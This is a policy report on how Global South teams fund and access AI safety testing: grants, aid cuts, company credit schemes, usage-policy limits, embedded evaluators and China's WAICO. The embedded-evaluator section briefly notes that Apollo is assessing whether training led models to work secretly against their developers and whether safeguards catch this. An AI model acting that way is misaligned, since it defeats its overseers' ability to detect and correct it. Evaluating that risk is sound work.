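### How long grants last and what they cover

Applicants often complain that grants are too short to build anything lasting, though this is truer of some funders than others. IDRC gives many AI4D labs four years, but it gave only 24 months to the *Gender and Responsible AI Network (GRAIN) scaling hub* and 12 months to *AI and digital governance*, a project on Global South views of the subject. The largest of these grants, for the *Africa Compute Initiative*, lasts three years.

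| Grant or request | Total | Length | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Compute Initiative | CAD8,373,900 | 36 months | CAD232,600 |
| GRAIN scaling hub | CAD1,004,500 | 24 months | CAD41,900 |
| UCT, African Growth and AI Network | CAD1,697,000 | 48 months | CAD35,400 |
| Makerere University lab | CAD1,000,000 | 48 months | CAD20,800 |
| AI and digital governance | CAD134,000 | 12 months | CAD11,200 |
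| BASE (requested) | US$350,950 | 6 months | US$58,500 |
| CAIRN (requested) | US$27,800 | 6 months | US$4,600 |

BASE asked for more per month than the Makerere lab receives, even before converting the currencies. But the lab can hire a doctoral student and keep them until they finish, which is impossible with only six months of funding. Hakuzimana says one of the most likely ways for CAIRN to fail is not winning a further $100,000 to $250,000, and he would have to spend part of his six months applying for it.

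Another complaint is that funders won't pay overheads, meaning shared costs such as rent and accounting. CAIRN's request excludes them. BASE included a buffer of about 15 per cent for administration and unexpected costs. AI4D allocates 9.1 per cent to indirect costs, but FCDO lists this separately from payments to grantees, so it probably covers IDRC's own overheads. FCDO doesn't state what an African university can charge for overheads, so it is unclear whether the complaint applies to AI4D.

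New groups often need a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for them. The Cape Town fellowship spent 8 per cent of its budget on this. Hakuzimana is considering using a sponsor in the United States or Britain instead of registering CAIRN in Rwanda, South Africa or Kenya. A foreign sponsor may be quicker and make it easier for American donors to give, but the fee goes abroad, and the sponsor gains the experience of managing a grant instead of the local group.

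FCDO worries that a sudden increase in funding could overwhelm the few African institutions able to manage large grants. IDRC is therefore considering channelling the money through larger intermediaries, which would also train local institutions in financial management. This is sensible if the training works and the intermediaries then step aside. Otherwise, the local institutions will still be unable to take large grants in 2029 because they will have no experience managing them.

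### Who gets chosen, and who sets the agenda

BASE claims that Coefficient Giving and similar funders are unlikely to choose many of its researchers soon because the researchers live far away and are outside the usual AI safety networks. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have replied publicly. BASE cites no rejected applications as evidence, and it was itself still applying to Coefficient Giving. BASE also has ties to those networks. Two of its founders worked for the research training programme MATS, and one of its advisers is a director of MATS and decides where some of Manifund's money goes as a regrantor for the site.

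The claim is still plausible. Assessing a stranger's work takes time, and for a small grant this can cost a large part of the sum. Relying on colleagues' recommendations is cheaper, but it favours applicants who already know the right people. Hakuzimana set aside $2,000, or 7 per cent of his request, to attend an effective altruism conference in New York, which he calls the most important fundraising event in the field. The grant to Abungu shows that distance alone doesn't exclude an applicant, though his Cambridge connection means he is not unknown to the field.

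Public funders also exclude some researchers, for other reasons. Canada bars its research agencies from funding researchers with ties to certain named organisations. In 2025 Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) was checking how many potential grantees in Asia and the Pacific this would affect.

Funders' influence on research subjects is easiest to see in Cape Town, where the UCT AI Initiative was a partner in both the fellowship and the African Hub. People concerned with advanced AI funded the fellowship, whose fellows studied whether AI agents cooperate, while development agencies fund the hub, which is mapping harms in African countries. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* says the organisers hoped the fellowship would inform the hub's research, but the hub's first advertised project shows no sign of this yet.

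Applicants also adjust their work to suit donors. BASE covers both safety and ethics, but it told donors on Manifund that it would raise money for ethics separately so that their donations could go to existential risk. AI4D expects grantees to take account of gender and disability. The AI4D-funded health centre in Latin America, for instance, required applicants to include gender equality in their project designs.

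Researchers might have chosen the same subjects even with unrestricted money. A Kenyan health researcher may care about gender equality as much as IDRC does. According to FCDO, grantees reported no major change of direction when Britain joined the programme, although people rarely criticise a funder in its own review. AI4D has also changed plans that didn't work. When few women with disabilities applied for its scholarships, the organisers combined the selection of women and of people with disabilities. A better test of donor influence would be to give ten teams money without a set subject and see how many still chose jobs, gender or existential risk.

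### Aid cuts in 2025 and 2026

Britain is cutting its aid to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027/28. FCDO's budget for regional and country programmes will be 43 per cent lower in 2028/29 than in 2024/25, according to Bond's *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026). Bond represents British aid charities, which stand to lose money, but it takes the figure from FCDO's own plans.

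There is no public evidence that AI4D has lost any of its £53 million. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one line for technology in FCDO's plans, worth £70 million over three years, and couldn't tell whether it includes AI4D. After the first year, FCDO had about £46.5 million of its commitment to AI4D left. Spread evenly over the other four years, that is about £35 million for the three years of the plan, or half of the £70 million. If AI4D is funded from that line, protecting it would leave only about £35 million for FCDO's other technology programmes.

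Canada is also cutting aid. Its 2025 budget cuts IDRC's funding by $11.4 million in the year from April 2026, rising to $23.5 million a year after five years, CJME reports. Those cuts are about 7 and 15 per cent of the $159.4 million that parliament had allocated for the current year. They are part of a $2.7 billion reduction in Canadian aid over four years, according to Cooperation Canada.

The American aid agency USAID had agreed to help pay for AI4D's computing project before the US government broke up the agency in 2025. The project went ahead without USAID and held an inception workshop in June 2026. IDRC no longer lists USAID as a member of the AI4D Funders Collaborative, which still includes Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation.

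The cuts also affect oversight. Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), warns in its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) that predictable funding is a main factor in whether aid works. ICAI's own programme budget fell by 40 per cent in April 2026, which makes an independent check on a programme as small as AI4D less likely.

IDRC can't easily replace British money if FCDO doesn't renew the programme in 2029. According to IDRC's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), other donors already provided 42 per cent of its income before the Canadian cuts began. A lab that wants to keep its researchers beyond March 2029 should therefore look for another source of salaries well before then, ideally its own university or government.

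## Partnerships with Western AI companies

Aid agencies and foundations can pay researchers' salaries but can't provide access to GPT or Claude, so a team that wants to test these models in Hausa has to deal with OpenAI or Anthropic. If it needs a lot of computing power, it may also have to deal with Google, Microsoft or Amazon. For each offer, it helps to ask what the company supplies, to whom, on what terms, and whether any of it is for safety research. Most of the large offers help people use AI, while those meant for safety research are usually worth about $1,000 each.

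### Credits and cloud programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers free API credits, which pay for prompts that software sends to a model. The terms are in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Cloud companies instead give credits for processing time, and Adan and colleagues compared the companies' published conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI invited new applications for a scheme for scientists. The rules are in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

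| Programme | What it supplies | Who can get it | Main terms | For safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Universities, research organisations and non-profits in supported countries | Credits expire after 12 months; public models only | Yes, and for work on AI's social effects |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority, where Claude is available | Standard models only; no explanation of rejections | Yes |
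| Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle research credits | Processing time | Research teams that apply | Credits expire; teams must reapply | Only if the team chooses |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three ChatGPT Plus accounts | Academics in science, engineering, mathematics and computing who have published in the past three years | Up to 12 months, in supported countries | No, for using ChatGPT in research |

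OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT, according to R&D World. This would help them write code or summarise papers, but safety tests usually involve sending thousands of prompts through the API, which a ChatGPT account doesn't cover. The OpenAI Academy launched with $1 million in API credits for developers in low- and middle-income countries, VentureBeat reported, but it aimed to promote economic growth in fields such as healthcare and farming rather than safety research. OpenAI gives researchers studying risks at most $1,000 each, so the same sum would fund 1,000 of them at that maximum.

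Whether $1,000 is enough depends on the test. EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude Fable 5 with gated access, risking a martech gap* gives the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an English prompt takes 100 tokens and the reply 400, each exchange costs about 2 cents. The same exchange in Hausa takes three times as many tokens and costs about 6 cents, so the grant pays for nearly 16,000 exchanges, and few teams would need more to test one model.

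Testing agents uses up the grant much faster. A long task with 900,000 tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $14 in English, and $28 in Hausa if half the text stays in English. At the Hausa price, the grant covers 35 tasks. Even if the agent behaved well in all of them, its true failure rate could be as high as 8 per cent, which is far too high for an agent that moves money at a bank.

One African team ran AfroBench on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI, then made a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, so that others could run it more cheaply.

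The wait for credits can be as much of a problem as the amount. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, then takes four to six weeks to issue credits. A team that just misses the March review may not get credits until August, and by then people may have moved on to a newer model. Anthropic reviews applications monthly but gets thousands of them, and applicants who hear nothing have to assume it turned them down.

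OpenAI doesn't transfer credits when a researcher changes university. This is a serious problem for researchers on successive one-year contracts, though only a minor one for professors. People without an institutional affiliation, including some who find the field through a weekend hackathon, aren't eligible for credits.

OpenAI (2025) encouraged early-stage researchers to apply and said it was especially interested in those with little money or institutional support. That describes many researchers in the Global South. However, neither company's description of its programme gives the number of recipients or their countries, so it's impossible to tell whether the preference makes any difference.

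### How usage rules limit tests

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests requires sending it harmful requests, which break the provider's rules. Anthropic takes action when the share of an account's prompts that violate its policy passes a threshold. That share is presumably close to zero for an ordinary customer, but it would be close to 100 per cent for a team running TukaBench's harmful prompts. Even AfriGuard, where half the prompts are harmless, would probably exceed the threshold. More thorough testing of refusals therefore makes a team's account look more like that of someone misusing the model.

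Researchers who get free credits from Anthropic aren't exempt from the policy. The company makes exceptions for people who already work closely with one of its employees, if the employee asks and an internal review approves. A Cape Town fellow with a mentor at the company might get an exception, but the Hausa team probably doesn't know anyone there. Anthropic also suggests its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find ways around a model's safeguards. The programme suits someone with a clever attack better than a team measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers to ordinary patients.

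OpenAI also requires researchers to follow its usage policy, and tells anyone it cuts off by mistake to appeal. An appeal might succeed, but the study stops in the meantime.

The companies have good reason to be careful, because anyone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Adan and colleagues cite calls for a "safe harbour", which would protect researchers who test models in good faith from bans and lawsuits. Anthropic's exemption already works a little like this for people its employees know. The company could extend it to teams that a university or a network such as Masakhane vouches for, without opening it to everyone who asks.

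### Structural capture

None of the commercial programmes that Adan and colleagues examined has public rules on what researchers may publish. A team therefore can't tell in advance whether a result that embarrasses the company would hurt its next application. Researchers who ask OpenAI for more credits have to describe their progress, so the company may learn about such a result before it decides.

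Adan and colleagues connect this to "structural capture", an idea they take from a 2021 article by the technology researcher Meredith Whittaker. Researchers who depend on a company's resources have a reason to avoid findings that could endanger their access, even if nobody at the company threatens them. Suppose the Hausa team has enough credits left for one more experiment. It could look for cases where the model helps with fraud, which might upset the company, or measure how well the model translates proverbs. Both are reasonable projects, so nobody outside the team would know if it chose proverbs to protect its access.

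This makes structural capture very hard to observe, since it mainly prevents experiments from being run. Adan and colleagues rate no project that relied on company credits above "partial" independence. But their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test without the provider's approval, so projects on credits were always likely to score badly. The ratings measure how exposed researchers were to pressure, and there is no evidence in these cases that a company changed or suppressed a result.

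The ratings may also be too generous to foundations. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluators' control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant period, while they count company credits as only partly under their control. But a foundation also decides whom to fund next. The speech project at Sunbird AI in Uganda, funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant, needed another grant to continue.

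Some research paid for by companies has published results that were probably unwelcome to them. AfroBench reported gaps between models' performance in English and in African languages, and its creators keep a public leaderboard. Masakhane's Uhura benchmark tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. Still, weak performance in African languages isn't a very threatening finding, because it is widely expected and a developer can advertise the improvement when its next model does better.

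In a harsher review in May 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. The criticism doesn't seem to have harmed METR, because Anthropic later gave METR's researchers much more access.

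METR's experience is good evidence that companies can tolerate criticism, but weaker evidence that an unknown team can safely rely on that tolerance. METR is famous in the field, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had cut it off. If Anthropic rejected a second application from a university in northern Nigeria, outsiders couldn't tell whether the first study was a reason.

Companies could reduce the pressure by letting someone else choose who gets the money. The Lacuna Fund, which helped pay for IrokoBench, already does something like this for datasets. Google's charity is one of its funders, along with the Rockefeller Foundation and IDRC, and grantees have to publish their data and results. OpenAI and Anthropic could give a block of credits to a similar fund each year and let it pick the projects.

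### Infrastructure deals and company research

The largest sums are for infrastructure. Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, an opinion piece that favours exporting American AI, reports that Microsoft has committed about $50 billion to AI infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade and that OpenAI has announced a partnership with India's Tata Group. In Africa, Segun and colleagues describe Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as increasingly prominent suppliers of cloud computing, including "sovereign" clouds meant to give governments more control. They worry that American and Chinese companies are taking part in "something of a digital land grab".

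Meridian International Center's *Betting on Billions of Builders* argues for accepting such offers. A handful of mostly American companies own a growing share of the world's computing power, and entering the business now costs more than most countries can afford. This is a strong reason to buy or rent from these companies, but a much weaker reason to accept whatever terms they propose, especially when the buyer is a government that may spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

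None of this is safety research, though a small part of it could be. Reserving 0.1 per cent of Microsoft's $50 billion for independent testing would provide $50 million, more than half of AI4D's budget. Before signing a cloud contract, a government could ask for processing time for its universities and a written right to test the systems it's buying and publish the results. It has far more bargaining power at that stage than its researchers have when they apply for credits.

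Governments may not think to ask, because they usually negotiate about growth and public services. In January 2026 Microsoft, the Kenyan government, the Indian organisation Wadhwani AI and the Kenyan company Qhala held a forum in Nairobi. *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda* (2026), an opinion piece in The Standard by one of the organisers, describes an agenda of stronger public systems and faster development, and criticises earlier international summits for concentrating on risk frameworks instead. OpenAI's project with the Gates Foundation to put AI tools in African clinics similarly emphasises using AI.

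Western companies also do safety research about developing countries without necessarily working with anyone there. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research studied cultural bias in medical language models, using herbal remedies from ten African countries. They developed two new measures of bias and examined the models' internal workings, which few African teams have managed. But they took their information about the remedies from published articles and World Health Organization guidelines, and Adan and colleagues found no author from an African institution on the paper. The study may well help African patients if developers act on it, but it did not help any African university to do similar research in future.

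Companies also hold records of misuse, which API credits don't let researchers access. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a self-described youth organisation had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments to try to influence Ghana's presidential election, and that it had banned the accounts. Segun and colleagues cite the case as an example of a risk to African democracy. Ghanaian researchers could study the posts that appeared online, but only OpenAI could see the prompts, the number of drafts and the requests the model refused.

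### Access to the strongest models

A team with credits can test only models that are already on sale. Pre-release testing is mostly limited to a few established partners. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said that external assessors had early access to its o3 model. It named no testers from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though its list may not have been complete.

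OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that independent assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims and catch its blind spots. A model's behaviour in Hausa is a likely blind spot for a company in San Francisco, so by its own reasoning OpenAI should want testers who speak Hausa.

Access to the most dangerous abilities has become even narrower. In September 2026 OpenAI decided to limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A hospital in Nairobi benefits from this, because criminals can't easily use the model against it. But Kenyan security researchers can't find out what Astra could do to Kenyan systems, or use it to look for weaknesses, unless OpenAI includes them.

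Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company disabled its two most capable models worldwide because foreign nationals might use them, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). A researcher in Brazil could lose access to a model this way without breaking any rule, even if Anthropic wanted to keep providing it. Better contract terms would help little, since a company can't promise its government will never intervene.

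Open-weight models, such as the Llama and Mistral models that CSIS's *An Open Door* discusses, avoid most of these problems. Once a team has downloaded one, it can send as many harmful prompts as it likes and repeat the same test in five years. Developing countries also have a growing choice of suppliers, including China, India and the Gulf states (Dhanani, *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, 2026). The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) found Indonesian developers choosing Chinese open models because they were cheaper. But ChatGPT still needs testing, because people in Nigeria will go on using it.

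### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. They could watch a model during training and question the people building it, far more than any credit scheme allows.

None of the evaluators the companies have named so far is an organisation from a developing country. Anthropic first chose Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture. It then gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, as UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Individual team members may come from anywhere, but no institution in the Global South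 gains experience or a say in which questions the evaluations address.

The selection has drawn other criticism. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and in an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators argued that embedded assessors shouldn't have significant commercial ties to the companies they examine. Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's four choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

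A new evaluator from Nairobi or São Paulo would also start with weaker rights than METR. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers what sort of material it left out. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, evaluators need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models operate and build a relationship with the company. This is understandable, but almost every potential evaluator in the Global South is new to Anthropic and would need its approval to publish the reports that might establish the evaluator's reputation.

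How much the absence of Global South evaluators matters depends on the subject of the evaluation. Apollo, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If Ireri and colleagues are right that misalignment is much the same everywhere, a team from California can study most of this as well as one from Kenya could. But some safeguards have to understand what a user writes, and an evaluator who tests these only in English won't discover that a filter fails in Hausa, even with complete access to the company's computers.

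The companies could fix part of this cheaply. METR or Apollo could take on two or three researchers from African, Indian or Latin American groups for each assessment and put them in charge of the tests in their own languages. The researchers would return home knowing how a frontier developer works, which they can't learn on a fellowship in Cape Town.

### Local companies as partners

Companies in developing countries can also contribute to testing. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained InkubaLM, a language model for five African languages, and tested it on six tasks, where it did about as well as larger models. Its 0.4 billion parameters need less than a gigabyte of memory at two bytes each, so a student could examine its internal workings on a laptop. The training data and the experience of building the model are also valuable in a region with few specialists.

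Lelapa tested its own model, and measured its performance rather than the harm it could do. The company also depended on Microsoft for eight powerful processors, supplied through free credits that Microsoft could have withdrawn. Adan and colleagues think Lelapa's venture funding gives it some protection, presumably because it could pay for computing elsewhere. A university team using the same credits would have less protection.

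Some of Qhala's work needed no processors. Its staff and other Kenyan researchers examined HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions. They found that it relied on expert opinion where stronger evidence existed, gave too little attention to tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. A model could therefore score well and still give poor advice in a Kenyan clinic. The researchers proposed a new test that would draw on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but they didn't build it, so nobody knows how differently models would score.

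A local company could help the Hausa team most by sharing its customers' questions. A firm that runs a chatbot for a Nigerian bank has thousands of real requests, with dialects and misspellings that invented prompts lack. The firm has no more reason than OpenAI to publish its failure rates, so it would be better for the firm to supply anonymised questions and for a university to run the test and decide what to publish.

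Local ownership doesn't guarantee access for safety researchers. Adan and colleagues also looked for a research access programme at Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, and found none on record. An African company with spare processors can deny researchers access as easily as Microsoft can, but its government may find it easier to persuade than Microsoft.

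## Partnerships with China's government, companies and research bodies

Western offers come mostly from companies, and researchers can apply for many of them directly. China's largest offers come from its government and go to other governments, so the Hausa team would need a Nigerian ministry to take one up. These government offers include training, computing power, data and membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new international body in Shanghai. Chinese companies also publish models that the team could download without permission. Few of the Chinese offers are meant for safety research, though the models are useful for it.

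### China's plans since 2024

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution China had proposed on AI capacity building, and in September China published its own capacity-building plan. "Capacity" can mean the ability to use, build or test AI, and China's later plans are mostly about using and building it.

The governance plan of July 2025 has 13 points, printed in full in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of them concern data centres, data, open-source software, energy, and the use of AI in industry, farming and public services. Only the tenth is mainly about safety. It calls for studies of AI risks, a system for testing and assessing them, shared information about threats, emergency plans, and research to make models easier to interpret. The English translation uses the term "security governance", but the Chinese word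 *anquan* means both safety and security, which is why the point covers both data protection and unsafe models.

Under some of the plan's smaller safety items, governments should regularly evaluate the AI systems they use in hospitals, schools and transport, and standards bodies should work faster on safety standards. The point on capacity building encourages leading AI countries to offer developing ones joint laboratories and "mutual recognition platforms for security assessment". The plan sets no budget or deadline for any of this.

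Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results. This could save a lot of money for a health ministry with no testers of its own. But if a laboratory in Shanghai approved an AI clinic assistant after testing it in Chinese and English, and Nigeria accepted the result, nobody would know how often the assistant gives wrong advice in Hausa. Ireri and colleagues describe this portability problem. Recognising the certificate would make it worse because the ministry would have less reason to run its own test. Mutual recognition would work better if each country added tests in its own languages and if China also accepted results from Nigeria.

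China's National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, issued the next plan with other departments on 17 July 2026. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) names five of the plan's eight areas: better data, access to computing power, open-source development, wider use of AI, and digital skills. Safety is not among the five, although the plan says the open-source ecosystem should be secure and well governed. The commission also published ten case studies of AI applications from China's cooperation with other countries.

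### The 5,000 training places

At the conference where officials released this plan, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, Caixin Global reports. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year.

How much training this provides depends on how long each place lasts. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes the offer as "training and seminar opportunities", which could include anything from a short seminar to a long course. The programme would provide about 96 years of full-time study in total if every place were a one-week seminar, or 1,250 years if every place were a three-month fellowship like the one in Cape Town.

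The subject of the training matters as much as its length. A civil servant who learns to use a chatbot for tax letters can't necessarily tell when it gives taxpayers wrong advice. Reserving one place in twenty for safety testing would train 250 people, more than twelve times the number of researchers the African Hub in Cape Town plans to train. Governments that nominate trainees could ask China to reserve these places, which would cost it very little.

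Xi also promised to set up centres for AI applications with several regional groups and to provide 30 countries with Mazu, an AI weather-warning system. Good flood warnings could save many lives. Mazu is an application of AI rather than safety research, but a national weather service could use it to study safety by recording every flood the system missed and every false alarm. The service would need the right to keep and publish those records, and should ask for it before installing the system.

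| Offer | What it supplies | To whom | Main terms | For safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pledge | 5,000 places over five years | Developing countries | Subjects and length not specified | Not specifically |
| Application centres | Help with using AI | Regional groups, including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League | Not specified | No |
| Mazu | Weather warnings | 30 countries | Not specified | No |
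| WAICO membership | A vote, joint projects and contact with suppliers | Any state that the Council admits | Annual contributions; at least a year's notice to leave | One of its four purposes |
| Open-weight models | Downloadable parameters | Anyone with the hardware | The developer's licence | If the researcher chooses |

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls it the world's first intergovernmental organisation of its kind. This is true only if one excludes the Global Partnership on AI, an older group linked to the OECD.

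#### Who has signed

Press reports give WAICO 29, 37 or 38 members, mainly because more countries signed after the ceremony. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists the original 29. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists the same countries. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight brought the total to 37. In November a spokesman for China's foreign ministry gave the number as 38 but didn't name the newest signatory, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

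Apart from China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, all the countries on SESEC's list are in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or the rest of Asia. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or Nigeria. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a regional security group's declaration on AI. The nine countries it names have all signed the treaty. India also belongs to the group, but the declaration doesn't list it.

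Thirteen of WAICO's signatories are African. In the UN advisory body's 2024 count, only six African countries were party to any of the seven AI initiatives. At least seven of WAICO's African signatories had therefore been party to none of them, which supports China's claim that it is including countries that others left out. Joining WAICO doesn't seem to prevent cooperation with the West, since Kenya has signed the treaty and also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

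A country that signs the treaty must still ratify it to become a full member. The treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who examined it article by article. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China's foreign ministry says China was the first country to do so. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that Russia's government had accepted the treaty by 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

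WAICO's legal start date is less certain. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026, but the site gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. China and Russia also account for only two ratifications, so a third country would have had to ratify by then.

Officials from the signatory countries held a preparatory meeting in Shanghai on 17 July. The Chinese side presented its experience with AI, suggested areas of work and listened to the others, but Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) reports no decisions. On 9 November the foreign ministry was still referring to preparations to set up WAICO. WAICO's Council, which will make its decisions, can't start work until the treaty is in force.

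#### Votes

WAICO has two organs, a Council of all its members and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council elects its chair and meets in full session once a year. It can act only if at least two-thirds of the members are present, and it must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed at the minimum quorum, if everyone votes |
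|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With 20 of 29 members present, a two-thirds majority is 14 votes, and with two of three present, it is two. Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 and one. With three members, a single vote would be enough only if the other country present abstained and abstentions didn't count as votes. His broader concern is still valid, because if only three countries ratify, two of them could make decisions for a self-described world organisation.

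If all 38 countries were present and voting, a proposal would need 26 votes, so 13 countries could block it. The African signatories on SESEC's list could do that by themselves if they voted together. China couldn't block a proposal alone, because the voting rules that Magliveras describes give it no veto. On paper, these rules give developing countries far more control than they have over, for example, the evaluators that Anthropic invites into its offices.

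A country that gets its training and cloud services from China may hesitate to vote against China. China also proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and holds the official copy of the treaty. Whoever runs the Secretariat and drafts the proposals will have much influence, because members that can't spare staff for AI policy will find it easier to accept a draft than to write another one. Kazakhstan's president has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, which would move some of the work out of Shanghai.

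#### Money

Members will pay annual contributions based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each country's wealth and ability to pay.

In a hypothetical example of such a system, if China were in a class that paid 50 units and each of the other 37 members paid one, China would pay 57 per cent of the 87-unit budget and have one vote in 38. This would be generous to members such as Lesotho or Togo, but WAICO would find it hard to survive a serious quarrel with China.

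WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and other organisations. The Council has to approve each contribution, and the money must not distort the organisation's purposes. Even so, Huawei or an American company could help fund a body that recommends technical standards for its own products. The structural capture that threatens university teams could then affect an international organisation. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects, which gives it a reason to start new ones and less reason to publish a test showing that one of them is unsafe.

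#### Safety in the treaty

The treaty lists four purposes for WAICO. Three are about making AI available to everyone, cooperating on its development and narrowing the gap between countries. The fourth is to jointly address the risks of AI and promote AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy.

The six functions that follow say more about what the organisation will do:

- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it
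- cooperation on capacity building
- coordination of national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- scientific cooperation and open-source development
- support for global governance, in line with the UN's work
- cooperation with other international organisations

Safety research could fit under the second or fourth function, and safety rules under the third. But the list doesn't include testing models, collecting accident reports or checking whether members follow the rules. The treaty also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so autonomous weapons are outside its scope. SESEC's three priorities for the organisation are capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Trivium China, a research firm, regards the July 2026 plan as WAICO's to-do list, even though the plan doesn't mention the organisation (*New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push*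 (2026)). If so, WAICO will mostly work on supplying and using AI.

Some lawyers wanted a very different organisation. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, responded to China's 2025 proposal by suggesting a body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Such powers would probably have kept many countries, including China, from signing.

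The members' requests also help explain the treaty's emphasis. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's government gave similar reasons for joining, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, though it also mentioned common approaches to safe development. Thailand's prime minister was more concerned with misuse and wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking, but Thailand isn't on SESEC's list of signatories.

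Members could still give safety a larger role without changing the treaty, because the Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Kenya, which has a safety institute, could propose a group on testing in low-resource languages. If all 38 countries voted, Kenya would need 25 others to agree. The response would be a good early sign of how seriously members take WAICO's fourth purpose.

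### Chinese models and cloud services

Analysts cited by Financial Express divide power over AI into four layers: access to chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. China can offer a lot in the last two. It is less able to offer chips, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced processors since 2022. A Chinese company that gives processing time to researchers in Ethiopia may be giving away something scarce at home, whereas model weights cost almost nothing to copy.

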